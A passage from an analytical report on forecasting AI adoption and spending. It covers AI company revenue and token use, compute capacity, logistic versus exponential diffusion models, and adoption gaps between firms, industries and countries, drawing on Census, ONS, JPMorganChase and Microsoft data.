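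Anthropic's revenue run rate rose by 14% in October, while Ramp's customers increased their token spending on Anthropic by only 0.5%. The run rate also includes sales to consumers, foreign customers and large companies that do not use Ramp. A flat month among American firms on one payments platform is therefore poor evidence that an AI company's sales have stopped growing.

OpenAI's revenue has been less steady. The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* reports a rise of nearly 50%, apparently from the second quarter, after slower growth. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of both September and November, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026), while quarterly results were almost 20% below the company's projections. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter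 as its adjusted losses widen*, cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI is still far from profitable.

OpenAI is also an example of volume growing with few new adopters. Its revenue rose by almost half in the third quarter, while the share of Ramp's customers paying it rose only from about 39.5% in the figures published in June to 40.6% in September and October. Much of OpenAI's revenue comes from consumers and from firms outside Ramp, but adoption growth among Ramp's customers is too small to explain such an increase. Two flat months in the autumn are as weak a basis for predicting a plateau as Ramp's single flat month in 2025.

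### Does computing capacity limit use?

Running a model to answer requests, called inference, takes chips. In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, Juniewicz and You (2026) estimate that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. It grew roughly sixfold in 2023, when companies rushed to buy chips after ChatGPT's launch. Epoch AI, which published the estimate, sees some signs of further slowing, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between generations of chips.

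Use depends on the total number of chips in operation, not only on new sales. Emberson estimates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that this total has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports 2.6-fold growth in the latest year. A slowdown like this is expected if sales keep growing at a constant 2.5-fold a year, because the early surge matters less over time and growth in the total settles at 2.5-fold too.

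Raw computing speed understates how many tokens newer chips can deliver, because inference also depends on memory and on the links between chips. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) proposes an index that takes these into account. By that measure, capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, according to *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li, 2026).

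Token growth of 21-fold a year, the pace implied by Ramp's October figures, would far exceed that. The number of tokens delivered per unit of capacity would have to double every five and a half months. Smaller models and better software can raise output per chip, and companies can move chips from training to inference, but such gains are not guaranteed to continue at that speed. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) also finds that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply them.

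Prices suggest that a shortage of computing capacity was not the main limit on AI use in the autumn of 2026. Providers cut prices, whereas they could have raised them if customers had been competing for scarce capacity. This evidence isn't conclusive, because providers can also ration use with caps or slower service, and Amodei has accepted that Anthropic may run short of capacity. Firms' move to cheaper models also reduces the pressure on capacity, because smaller models need less computing per token.

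Supply over the next two years is easier to forecast than demand, because chip production depends on shipments of high-bandwidth memory, a scarce component. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, estimated from projected shipments to the end of 2027 that the new chips could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents using today's most capable models, or billions using cheaper ones, though slow construction of data centres could delay them. That many agents could easily work more hours than all American knowledge workers do. The weekend data from Ramp give little sign yet that firms would find that much work for them.

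EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic has signed $900.9 billion of purchase and lease commitments, nearly all for computing, and expects to incur $451.6 billion of that by the end of 2030. That averages a little over $100 billion a year, compared with about $40 billion a year at the third-quarter 2026 rate. Anthropic may buy more than it has committed to, but its contracts do not depend on another year of tenfold growth.

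### Which series still grow at a constant rate

| Series | Earlier growth | Latest growth |
|---|---|---|
| Share of Ramp customers paying for AI | 44% in the year to March 2026 | 28% in the year to September 2026 |
| AI spending by Ramp customers | 13-fold in the year to January 2026 (tokens only) | 1.65% in October, or 22% a year |
| Token use | 18-fold from December 2025 to September 2026 | about 29% in October, or 21-fold a year |
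| Payments to AI businesses on Stripe | 140% a year | 80% a year |
| Anthropic's revenue | 17-fold a year, to Q2 2026 | 4.6-fold a year, in Q3 2026 |
| Computing power of chips sold | sixfold in 2023 | 2.5-fold a year since 2024 |

Chip sales since 2024 are the clearest case of growth at a constant rate, and token use may be another. Goldman Sachs's estimate implies that token use grows about 35% a month, and Ramp's figures imply about 29%, which is close given how different the two samples are. Growth has slowed in every measure of money and in the share of firms paying. All are still rising, and slower percentage growth doesn't show where they will level off.

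Token forecasts depend heavily on the price assumed. October's 21% price fall was unusually steep. The price fell by about 10% a month on average between March and late October, if Ramp's two price figures are comparable. At that pace it would fall by about 71% in a year. If spending grew by 22% that year, token use would grow about fourfold, close to the growth in inference capacity and far below the 21-fold growth that October alone implies.

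## Differences between industries and firms

A national adoption rate is an average over industries at very different stages of adoption. In the survey ending on May 3, 2026, the U.S. Census Bureau found that 39.7% of firms in the information sector, which includes software, publishing and telecommunications, had used AI in the previous two weeks. The figure was 33.9% in finance and insurance, about 14% in retail and 19.8% for all firms. Applying a national forecast to a single industry requires knowing whether these gaps are widening or narrowing, and the two forecasting methods lead to different conclusions.

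### Measuring a gap

If a leader with 40% adoption and a laggard with 20%, roughly the rates for the information sector and the average American firm, both grow by 50% a year, they reach 90% and 45% after two years. The laggard's adoption rate stays at half the leader's, but the gap between them widens from 20 percentage points to 45. The exponential forecast becomes impossible after 2.3 years, when the leader's rate passes 100%.

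Now suppose that both follow logistic curves with a ceiling of 100% and log-odds that rise by 0.5 a year. The leader's log-odds start at −0.41 and the laggard's at −1.39. Both rise at the same speed, so the difference between them, d, stays at 0.98. The laggard is on the leader's curve, d/0.5 or about two years behind. The gap in percentage points is widest when the leader is as far above 50% as the laggard is below it, and at that moment it equals

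(e^(d/2) − 1)/(e^(d/2) + 1)

For d = 0.98, the gap between the pair peaks at 24 points after 1.8 years, then shrinks to 18 points by year four and 10 by year six.

With ceilings of 90% and 50%, and q still at 0.5, the gap grows to 38 points by year six and approaches 40.

| | Leader and laggard after 2 years | Gap in points | Ratio | Difference in log-odds | Gap after 6 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
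| Starting position | 40% and 20% | 20 | 2.0 | 0.98 | |
| Constant growth of 50% a year | 90% and 45% | 45 | 2.0 | 2.40 | impossible |
| Logistic, both ceilings 100% | 64% and 40% | 24 | 1.6 | 0.98 | 10 |
| Logistic, ceilings 90% and 50% | 62% and 32% | 29 | 1.9 | 1.22 | 38 |

The gap in percentage points widens at first under all three assumptions, so a widening gap does not show which one is correct. A constant ratio suggests exponential growth, while a constant difference in log-odds suggests identical logistic curves a fixed time apart. A growing difference in log-odds is harder to interpret because it can result from unequal ceilings or from a steeper curve for the leader. Griliches found steeper curves in the corn regions that gained most from hybrids.

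### Large and small American firms

Between January and October 2026, large American firms increased their lead over the average on all three measures. The table uses Willison's averages of six consecutive Census surveys for firms with 250 or more employees. The October figure for all firms is estimated by assuming that adoption rose steadily between May and October.

| | Six surveys to January 25, 2026 | Six surveys to October 4, 2026 |
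|---|---|---|
| Firms with 250 or more employees | about 30% | 40.7% |
| All firms | 18% | about 23.5% |
| Gap in points | 12 | 17 |
| Ratio | 1.67 | 1.73 |
| Difference in log-odds | 0.67 | 0.80 |

Large firms would have reached 37.5% in October if the difference in log-odds had stayed at 0.67, and 39.2% if the ratio of adoption rates had stayed the same. The actual figure, 40.7%, is above both, although the starting figure is rounded and a true value of 31% would raise the constant-ratio forecast to 40.5%. Eight months of data therefore fit proportional growth, or a steeper curve for large firms, better than two identical S-curves.

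The Census Bureau found that AI use rose between December 2025 and May 2026 among firms with at least 20 employees but did not change significantly among smaller ones. Smaller firms dominate the firm-weighted adoption rate, which was 18% last winter, compared with an employment-weighted rate of 32%. If the log-odds of both rates rise by 0.5 a year, the employment-weighted curve is about a year and a half ahead, so a forecast based on one rate would be off by about that long if applied to the other.

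Gaps between industries are harder to track because the series are short. The bureau found no statistically significant change in the information or finance sectors between December and May. Poets&Quants for Undergrads, a site about undergraduate business education, gives later figures of 43.7% for information and 36.0% for finance. These figures are undated but probably come from the summer, because the site's rates for the largest and smallest firms fall between those of May and October. The gap between the two sectors grew from 5.8 to 7.7 points, and the difference in log-odds from 0.25 to 0.32, but changes this small could easily be sampling noise.

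Firms' expectations implied that the gaps would stop widening. In May, about 42% of information firms and 17% of retailers expected to be using AI within six months, which would have left them 25 points apart instead of 26. By the later survey, information firms had already passed the share they had expected. The technology news site TechInformed describes a paper in which professional services and finance firms similarly underestimated, at the end of 2025, how much their use would grow by the second quarter of 2026. Leading industries seem to underestimate how fast they will adopt AI, so forecasts based on stated plans will probably show gaps closing too early.

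### New firms and old ones

Adoption does not rise steadily with firm size. In October 2026 it was 23.3% among firms with one to four employees, compared with 21.1% among those with five to nine and 22.1% among those with 10 to 19. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* calls this pattern J-shaped. One possible reason is that many of the smallest firms are new, and new firms can choose AI tools when they set up instead of changing established habits. Yotzov and colleagues found higher AI use at younger firms.

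JPMorganChase's *Understanding the use of AI among small businesses* (2026) provides the best data on firm age. It follows 4.6 million small firms with Chase business accounts from 2019 to 2025 and counts a firm as an adopter once it has paid for any of more than 500 AI tools, even if it later stops. Of the firms that first appeared in 2019, 1.2% paid for AI in their first month. The share was 1.6% for the 2023 cohort, 4.1% for the 2024 cohort and 6.5% for the 2025 cohort. The 2019 cohort took 77 months to reach 10% adoption, the 2022 cohort 37, the 2024 cohort 15 and the 2025 cohort about six.

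JPMorganChase concludes that the 2025 cohort adopted almost 13 times faster than the 2019 one. Most of that difference comes from the cohorts' different starting dates. If each cohort's firms started in the middle of their year on average, all seven cohorts reached 10% adoption between June 2025 and January 2026. Six-year-old and six-month-old firms got there at about the same time because cheap generative AI became available to all of them at once. Median first spending on AI was about $50 a month for firms that adopted in 2019 or 2021 and about $20 for those that adopted in 2024. This pattern fits the threshold account better than it fits slow persuasion. It would therefore be a mistake to extrapolate the falling number of months to the 2026 cohort as if it were a technology's doubling time.

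Firm age still has some effect. Firms founded in 2025 took six months to reach the adoption rate that older firms had reached over years, and adoption is rising faster in newer cohorts. If that continues, new firms will overtake old ones, and the national rate will rise as new firms replace closing ones, even if no existing firm changes whether it uses AI.

Businesses with employees are also more likely to have paid for AI. Their share rose from 9.6% in January 2023 to 26.1% in December 2025, while the share among businesses without employees rose from 4.0% to 15.3%. (Both final rates are higher than the cohort figures, possibly because the cohorts still include firms that have closed.) JPMorganChase describes a widening gap, and it did grow from 5.6 to 10.8 percentage points. But the ratio of the two rates fell from 2.4 to 1.7 and the difference in log-odds from 0.94 to 0.67, so businesses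 without employees were catching up on both of these more informative measures. Revenue does not seem to explain the gap, since employers with revenue of $250,000 or less had a rate of 27.6%, compared with 19% for larger businesses without employees. JPMorganChase suggests that a sole owner lacks the time and skills to set up the tools.

Productivity is a less reliable predictor. Yotzov and colleagues found that more productive firms used AI more, but the Bennett School of Public Policy (2026) at Cambridge found almost identical productivity among British adopters and non-adopters.

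### Two British surveys a year apart

British surveys allow a test over a full year and a larger rise in adoption. *AI Adoption Research* (DSIT, 2026), commissioned by the science and technology ministry, surveyed 3,500 firms by telephone in spring 2025 and found that 16% used AI. The ministry's successor, the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, published the second wave as *AI adoption survey 2026* (2026). *Nearly half of real estate businesses now use AI, government survey finds* (Ingham, 2026) reports that the rate had doubled to 32% in early 2026, based on 3,503 interviews.

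The table compares the actual 2026 adoption rates of two leading groups with two forecasts based on their 2025 rates. The first forecast assumes that each group's rate doubled, as the average rate did. The second assumes that the log-odds of each group's rate rose by the same amount as the log-odds of the average rate.

| | 2025 | Forecast, same percentage growth | Forecast, same rise in log-odds | Actual 2026 |
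|---|---|---|---|---|
| All firms | 16% | | | 32% |
| Information and communication | 43% | 86% | 65% | 61% |
| Large firms | 36% | 72% | 58% | 52% |

The S-curve forecast was much closer than the exponential forecast for both groups, though still four to six points too high. That error may be due to sampling, since a survey of this size includes few large firms. A ceiling below 100% would also slow adoption among the leaders. The exponential forecast missed by at least 20 points, too much to be sampling error. The gap between large firms and the average stayed at about 20 points, while the ratio of their adoption rates fell from 2.3 to 1.6.

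This differs from the American result, where the ratio of large firms' adoption to the average hardly changed. American adoption grew much less over the period measured, and the two methods are difficult to tell apart when adoption has moved only a few points. The British test is also weaker if the doubling is overstated, which it may be. ONS, Britain's statistics office, found that AI use among firms with 10 or more employees rose from around 12% in September 2023 to around 35% in June 2026. On those figures, the log-odds rose by 0.50 a year, about half the pace between the two government waves.

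According to the ONS, 58% of information and communication firms used AI in June 2026, compared with 13% of construction firms. If both industries follow the same logistic curve with a growth rate of 0.50 a year, construction is more than four years behind, and the gap will widen from 45 percentage points to a peak of about 50.

Larger firms are more likely to adopt AI, but they do not lead on every measure of how intensively they use it. ONS found that 17% of adopters with fewer than 10 employees used AI extensively, compared with 9% of those with 250 or more. ONS cautions that these questions are new and that large firms are often unsure how much of their staff's work involves AI. The average British adopter used 1.6 AI technologies, up only slightly from 1.4 in 2023, so most of the growth in AI use came from new adopters.

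### Why laggards hold back

Whether lagging firms catch up depends partly on what is holding them back. Ingham reports that 67% of British adopters and 78% of those planning to adopt named limited skills or understanding as a barrier, while 65% of non-adopters named the lack of a clear business case or proven return. Firms can learn skills from one another, much as the epidemic model assumes, so a skills shortage delays adoption but need not lower the ceiling. For firms without a business case, AI has not yet crossed the threshold at which adoption is worthwhile. If it never does for some of them, their industry will have a lower ceiling and the gap with other industries will last.

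Differences in adoption between industries can last for decades. The Economic Innovation Group notes that the first industrial robot went into use in 1961, and that sixty years later 12% of American manufacturing plants used robots, compared with 31% of plants making transport equipment. Few plants outside such industries had enough repetitive heavy work to justify the cost.

Firms' answers about whether AI is relevant to them change quickly, however. The share of British firms that considered AI irrelevant fell from 51% in 2025 to 38% in 2026. A forecaster who treated those firms as permanent non-adopters would have set the adoption ceiling at 49% in 2025 and 62% in 2026.

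Firms' plans also changed quickly. In 2025 only 5% of firms planned to adopt AI, but adoption then rose by 16 points. If the two samples are comparable, at least 11 of those points came from firms that had no plans a year earlier. DSIT found that 71% of adopters had considered AI for about a year before deploying it and 11% for two years. Respondents answered in whole years, so some in the first group probably took only a few months. A survey of plans misses too much of the coming year's adoption to be the basis of a forecast for software that a firm can start using the same day.

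### Why the total climbs more slowly than its parts

When industries adopt at different times, national adoption rises more slowly and over a longer period than adoption in any single industry. Suppose five industries of equal size each follow a logistic curve with q = 1.0 and a ceiling of 100%, with inflection points in years 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8. Each industry goes from 10% to 90% adoption in 4.4 years and gains at most 25 percentage points a year. Combined adoption takes 8.8 years to cover the same range and gains at most 10 points a year. Between years 1 and 7 it rises in almost a straight line.

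The stretching follows a simple rule. A firm's adoption date is its industry's inflection point plus the firm's own deviation from it, so the variances of the two add up:

(spread in the whole economy)² = (spread within industries)² + (spread between industries)²

In the example, adoption dates have a standard deviation of 1.8 years within each industry, and the industries' inflection points have a standard deviation of 2.8 years. Together, these give a standard deviation of 3.4 years for adoption dates across the whole economy.

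A forecaster who has seen only the first industry take off will overestimate how fast combined adoption will grow. In the year up to year 0, combined adoption roughly doubles, from 6.5% to 12.8%. Continued doubling would bring it to 50% in year 2, and a logistic curve through the same two points, with the correct ceiling of 100%, reaches 50% in year 2.6. Combined adoption actually reaches 50% in year 4. A forecaster who applies the national pace to a single industry will underestimate how quickly adoption there rises once it starts.

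The log-odds of the combined curve also stop rising in a straight line. They rise by 0.75 in the year before year 0, by about 0.4 a year around year 4, and then faster again as the last industries finish. Young proved that persuasion alone cannot make the log-odds speed up, but his proof assumes that everyone responds to the same population of adopters. If firms copy mainly their own competitors, a large industry that starts late can speed up national adoption even if prices and models do not change. That could explain part of the acceleration in the Census survey after May 2026.

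Industries may differ less in when they start adopting AI than in how quickly adoption grows. JPMorganChase found that adoption sped up after 2022 in every industry, but by the end of 2025 it ranged from 39.3% in information to 8.9% in construction and 5.4% in transport and warehousing. These different speeds also stretch out the national curve, because adoption keeps rising in the slowest industries long after it has levelled off in the others.

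### How one department can dominate the total

AI spending is concentrated by department as well as by firm. Kharazian reports that engineering teams accounted for 72% of the AI spending that Ramp could assign to a department in October 2026. Growth in a total is the average growth of its parts, weighted by their shares. If engineering spending doubled over the next year and all other spending grew by 10%, the total would grow by

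0.72 × 100% + 0.28 × 10% = 75%

A chart of the total would appear to show rapid growth throughout business, although most departments had hardly changed. Because engineering's share would have risen to 82%, the total would grow 84% the following year, and the trend would seem to be accelerating. If engineering then levelled off, growth in the total would fall below 2% almost at once.

Firm counts give a different picture of AI use. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* found that 52% of American adopters used AI in sales and marketing, 45% in strategy and business development and 41% in information technology, while production, sourcing and distribution came last. More than half of adopters used it in only one to three functions. Many departments therefore use AI without spending much on it.

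A fall in engineering spending from its summer peak has already slowed AI spending among Ramp's customers, whose total barely grew in October. Customer support partly made up for this, as its share of classified spending rose from 0.8% in June to 13.3% in October. Unless classified spending grew by more than 14% over those months, the combined spending of all other departments fell.

A second department could prolong growth in total spending, much as a new generation of products does, if it is large enough. Kharazian doubts that customer support is large enough, partly because its chatbots can run on cheaper models. If support spending grew more than fivefold to match engineering's present level and nothing else changed, the total would rise by 59%, compared with the 13-fold rise in token spending in the year to January 2026.

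## Differences between countries

Microsoft estimates that 73% of working-age people in the United Arab Emirates used generative AI in the second quarter of 2026, compared with 33% in the United States and 13% in Thailand. Forecasting whether these gaps will close raises the same problems as forecasting the gaps between industries. The data are also worse, because AI companies publish most of the country figures and each has data mainly on its own customers.

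### What each source counts

Microsoft publishes the only series that covers most of the world and has several releases. *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) defines the measure as the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product during the period. Microsoft estimates this share by scaling up anonymised activity records to account for each country's population, internet access and mix of devices. According to The Star's *AI use surges globally but rich-poor divide widens, Microsoft says* (2026), the records come mainly from Windows computers and from products such as Bing and Copilot, and only partly cover Apple devices. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) warns that the estimates for Russia, Iran and parts of China are especially uncertain. In poor countries, where many people go online only by phone,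 the estimate depends heavily on how Microsoft scales up from the computers it can observe.

Microsoft's figure of 33% for the United States is little more than half of the 61.8% of adults under 65 who said in the Real-Time Population Survey in May 2026 that they used generative AI. The two sources agree much better on the speed of growth. In Microsoft's figures, the log-odds of American use rose by 0.35 to 0.44 a year from the second half of 2025, depending on whether the half-year figure describes the middle or the end of that period. In the survey, they rose by 0.40 a year up to May. Microsoft's series is therefore probably a better guide to how fast AI use is growing than to how many people use it. If Microsoft's undercount differs between countries, it also distorts the gaps between them.

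Anthropic publishes an index of Claude use by country, last updated in June 2026. It measures use per 100,000 working-age people, so a country can score high because many people use Claude or because a few use it heavily. OpenAI ranks countries by ChatGPT messages per person, and its latest ranking covers 2025. It publishes only the ranks, which do not show how far apart two countries are and would stay the same if use doubled everywhere.

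Eurostat, the European Union's statistics office, surveys firms, so its data show how many firms use AI but not how many of their workers do. The European Working Conditions Survey interviews a random sample of workers face to face, which is a stronger method than using company records or paid online panels. However, its latest interviews are from 2024, which is old for data on AI use.

### Levels and recent changes

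Microsoft published its second-quarter estimates for 147 economies on September 21, 2026. The second-quarter figures below come from the Thai news agency อินโฟเควสท์ (2026) and from *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家. The South African figures come from IT-Online.

| | Second half of 2025 | Q1 2026 | Q2 2026 | Rise in log-odds over the whole period |
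|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 64.0% | 70.1% | 73.3% | 0.43 |
| Singapore | 60.9% | 63.4% | 64.3% | 0.15 |
| Norway | 46.4% | 48.6% | 49.4% | 0.12 |
| France | 44.0% | 47.8% | 49.6% | 0.23 |
| United Kingdom | 38.9% | 42.2% | 43.7% | 0.20 |
| South Korea | 30.7% | 37.1% | 40.6% | 0.43 |
| United States | 28.3% | 31.3% | 33.0% | 0.22 |
| Japan | 19.1% | 22.5% | 24.7% | 0.33 |
| South Africa | 21.1% | 23.1% | | |
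| Thailand | | 12.4% | 13.4% | |

Evidence on the poorest countries is more limited. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* estimated that AI use was below 10% in some of the least developed countries of sub-Saharan Africa and Asia in the first half of 2025.

The values in the last column range from 0.12 to 0.43. They would all be the same if every country were on the same logistic curve with a 100% ceiling and differed only in its starting date. The Emirates and Singapore were almost level a year earlier, at 59.4% and 58.6%, and are now nine points apart. Norway's slow growth might mean it is approaching a ceiling not far above 50%, but the Emirates passed that level without slowing down.

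Every country with figures for all three periods gained fewer points in the second quarter than in the first, and the world's gain fell from 1.5 points to 1.0. The smaller gains don't necessarily mean that growth slowed. If the half-year figure averages July to December, the first gain covers about four and a half months and the second covers three, so worldwide growth was a third of a point a month in both.

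Ranks can also confuse comparisons, because a country's adoption can grow while its rank stays the same. The headline of MediaPost's *Microsoft Tracks AI Adoption, U.S. Stalls* (2026) fits the US rank, which stayed at 21st, but the US user share rose by 1.7 points in the same quarter.

### Is the gap between rich and poor countries growing?

Microsoft divides the world into a Global North of rich industrial countries, including Japan and South Korea, and a Global South that covers most of Africa and Latin America and parts of Asia.

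| | Global North | Global South | Gap in points | Ratio | Difference in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 | 1.75 | 0.68 |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 | 1.75 | 0.69 |
| Q1 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 | 1.79 | 0.73 |
| Q2 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 | 1.78 | 0.74 |

The gap in AI adoption between the North and the South is growing in percentage points and in log-odds, while the ratio between their adoption rates has barely changed. Microsoft wrote in May that adoption in the North was growing more than twice as fast as in the South, which is true in percentage points (2.8 against 1.3). In relative terms, adoption grew by 11% in the North and 9% in the South. In the second quarter, relative growth was slightly faster in the South, at 5.2% against 4.7%. The nearly constant ratio and the widening log-odds gap fit exponential growth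 at a common rate better than a fixed delay on one logistic curve, although the last change in the log-odds gap, from 0.73 to 0.74, is within rounding error.

These figures support very different forecasts. The next table starts from the second quarter of 2026 and treats the growth since the first half of 2025 as one year's growth. In the last row, each group's ceiling is the share of its people who have internet access.

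| Assumption | North, mid-2031 | South, mid-2031 | Gap in points | Eventual gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant percentage growth | 91% | 47% | 44 | impossible |
| Logistic, ceilings 100%, each group at its own speed | 65% | 40% | 25 | 0 |
| Logistic, ceilings 100%, both at the average speed | 62% | 44% | 18 | 0 |
| Logistic, ceilings 90% and 66%, each group at its own speed | 63% | 37% | 26 | 24 |

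The second and fourth rows give almost the same gap in 2031, but the gap eventually closes in one and is permanent in the other. Five more years of adoption data might not be enough to distinguish the two cases.

The gap can widen even while most new users live in poor countries. The three rates for the second quarter imply that about 79% of the world's working-age people live in the South. Its gain of 3.1 points in a year, though smaller than the North's, therefore accounts for about two thirds of the rise in the world's adoption rate. A forecast of worldwide use depends mostly on countries with poor data, above all China, where Microsoft estimated adoption at 16.4% in the first quarter.

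### Job mix as a predictor

Much of the difference between countries follows the kind of work people do. Murugan, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *The Jagged Global Economy*, calculated how exposed each of 141 countries is to AI, where exposure means the share of working time that current AI could in principle save. They took a score for each occupation and averaged the scores by the number of people employed:

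national exposure = sum of (workers in occupation × occupation's score) ÷ all workers

A country's exposure to AI is the average score of its workers' jobs. The scores come from the International Labour Organization, whose researchers asked 1,640 workers to judge how far AI could automate a sample of tasks, had experts review the answers, and trained a model to score the remaining tasks. Exposure ranges from 0.14 in Burundi to 0.37 in Luxembourg. Office and professional jobs account for 61% of employment in the United States, 14% in India and 5% in Mozambique, where 73% of workers are in agriculture.

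Murugan and colleagues then compared exposure with the three companies' data. They report that a fitted line accounts for 77% of the variation between countries in Claude use, 81% in OpenAI's ranking and 61% in Microsoft's adoption rates. An increase of 0.10 in exposure, roughly the difference between India and the United States, goes with 12 times as much Claude use per person and an adoption rate about 20 percentage points higher on Microsoft's measure.

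The fit is impressive, but exposure is hard to separate from wealth. The share of white-collar jobs explains 91% of the variation in exposure, and national income per head explains 77%. Income alone, with an R-squared of 0.84, predicts Claude use better than exposure does. Adding exposure to a model that already includes income and the white-collar share barely improves the prediction for any of the three companies. Rich countries also have better internet access, more education and more money to spend on software, any of which could be the real cause. Murugan and colleagues say that exposure is not a forecast of adoption.

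Similar exposure also does not guarantee similar use. Japan's exposure score is 0.316 and France's is 0.319, a difference that should correspond to less than one percentage point of adoption, but France has twice Japan's share of users in Microsoft's second-quarter figures. The United Arab Emirates has the highest adoption in the world but an exposure score of only 0.281. Exposure scores for China, Canada and Saudi Arabia are missing because those countries lack detailed employment data.

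### What a snapshot can say about speed

All three comparisons are cross-sections, which look at many countries at a single point in time. They can show which countries use AI more and what else those countries have in common, but they cannot by themselves show how fast adoption is growing in any country or where it will level off.

If a more exposed country has 40% adoption and a less exposed one has 20%, the second may be following the same curve some years behind, or it may be heading for a ceiling half as high. Data from a single date, and any line fitted to them, would be the same in either case.

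The line also does not show how adoption changes within one country over time. Along the line, the 3.1 points of adoption that the South gained in the latest year correspond to a 0.015 rise in exposure, and national job mixes rarely change that much in a year. Better models, lower prices and growing familiarity are more plausible causes of the year's growth. Their effect does not show up in a cross-section because they are much the same for all countries on any given date.

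Microsoft's successive releases allow a rough test of whether exposure predicts how fast adoption grows as well as its level. Seven countries in the first table have an exposure score and three adoption figures. Among these, Singapore is the most exposed and had the second-slowest rise in log-odds, while the United Arab Emirates is the least exposed and had the fastest. Japan, France, Norway and the United States have nearly the same exposure, but their rises ranged from 0.12 to 0.33. The sample is small, covering seven rich countries over less than a year, and including poor countries might change the result. But on this evidence, a forecaster should not use the exposure line to set a country's growth rate.

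### The same jobs, different use

The exposure index gives an occupation the same score in every country, but workers in the same occupation use AI more in some countries than in others. In *From Exposure to Adoption*, Henseke (2026) studied this using the European Working Conditions Survey of about 36,600 workers in 35 countries, most of them interviewed in the first half of 2024. On average, 12% used generative AI in their jobs. National rates ranged from under 3% to about 25%.

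Henseke found that workers in more exposed occupations used AI more, and he calls the steepness of this relationship the exposure–adoption gradient. The gradient was steeper among graduates, people whose jobs involve abstract work such as analysis and writing, and employees with a say in how their workplace runs. It did not vary with workplace size or how routine the job was. Between countries, it was steeper where more workers regularly used computers, employers provided more training and jobs in general involved more abstract work. A country's job mix therefore indicates its potential for AI use, but some countries turn that potential into use much more readily than others.

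Part of the difference between national gradients may come from measuring them in percentage points. Suppose exposure raises the log-odds of using AI by the same amount in every country. Its effect in percentage points is then proportional to F(1 − F), where F is the adoption rate. This is 0.19 at 25% adoption and 0.03 at 3%, so the gradient would be more than six times as steep in a country at 25% as in one at 3%. The difference would disappear as the second country caught up.

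The survey's date matters for the same reason. In early 2024 most European countries were near the bottom of any S-curve, where it is hard to tell a late start from a low ceiling. If the log-odds of using AI at work rise by 0.42 a year, the pace among American workers up to spring 2026, a country at 3% is nearly six years behind one at 25%. That would be a long delay for software, but it would not be evidence that the country has a lower ceiling.

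Bick and colleagues trace most of the gap between the United States and Europe to demographics, the mix of firms and whether employers encourage workers to use AI. Henseke contrasts this with his own evidence, which points more to workers' skills, the content of their jobs and their influence at work. Employers can start encouraging AI use within months, but a workforce's skills take many years to change, so Henseke's explanation implies that lagging countries will catch up more slowly.

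### Fast arrival, uneven use

New technologies have reached poor countries sooner and sooner, while differences in how much each country uses them have grown. AI fits the first trend very well. Comin and Hobijn found that countries adopted past technologies an average of 45 years after their invention. Three and a half years after ChatGPT's launch, about one in six working-age people in the Global South was using generative AI.

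Some countries are catching up. Microsoft reports that twelve of the fifteen economies where AI use grew fastest between the first half of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026 were in Asia. AI users per head rose by 43% in South Korea, 36% in Thailand, 31% in Laos and 25% in Cambodia, compared with 20% in the Global North and 18% in the Global South as a whole. Thailand narrowed its gap with the North in ratio and log-odds, but the gap widened in percentage points because Thailand gained about three points and the North gained nearly five. Since the South as a whole did not catch up, many of its other countries must have fallen further behind.

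The evidence on intensity of use is less encouraging. Suppose two countries differ by 0.10 in exposure, and 10% of people use AI in the poorer one and 30% in the richer one, in line with the fit to Microsoft's data. Per head, the richer country then has three times as many AI users but 12 times as much Claude use, so each user would use Claude four times as much. This assumes that Claude has the same share of AI users in both countries, which is doubtful because many people buy it for programming. Some of the fourfold difference probably reflects Claude's popularity in rich countries rather than heavier use of AI in general.

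A single measurement cannot show whether a gap between countries will last. The best test would be to track Anthropic's per-person figures for the same countries over several years. Data from Japan, where AI use is relatively low for a rich country, hint that intensity of use can catch up too. In the first quarter of 2026, developers there uploaded 129% more code changes to GitHub than a year earlier, compared with 78% more worldwide. But these figures include code written without AI, and Japanese developers are not typical of people in poor countries.

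### Why national ceilings might differ

Farmers and builders have fewer tasks that a language model can speed up, so AI adoption may level off lower in countries with few office jobs. This limit is not firm, because at least a fifth of workers already use AI in four out of five American occupations, and Microsoft's measure also counts private use, which does not require an office job. Exposure scores also describe current technology, so they will rise if AI becomes useful for more kinds of work.

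**Access and skills.** Microsoft estimates that nearly four billion people lack the basics that AI use requires, such as electricity and an internet connection. In the Global South, 89% of people have electricity, 66% use the internet and 48% have digital skills, compared with 98%, 90% and 70% in the North. Dividing AI users by internet users gives 31% in the North and 23% in the South for the first quarter of 2026, which reduces the ratio between them from 1.79 to 1.30. Some of this connection between internet access and AI use is built into the data, because Microsoft uses internet access to calculate its AI estimates. The limit that internet access sets on AI adoption also rises as more people get online, just as the limit that computer ownership set on home internet use rose in the United States. The World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* adds weak management and institutions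 as constraints, and recommends cheap AI tools built for specific tasks and adapted to local languages.

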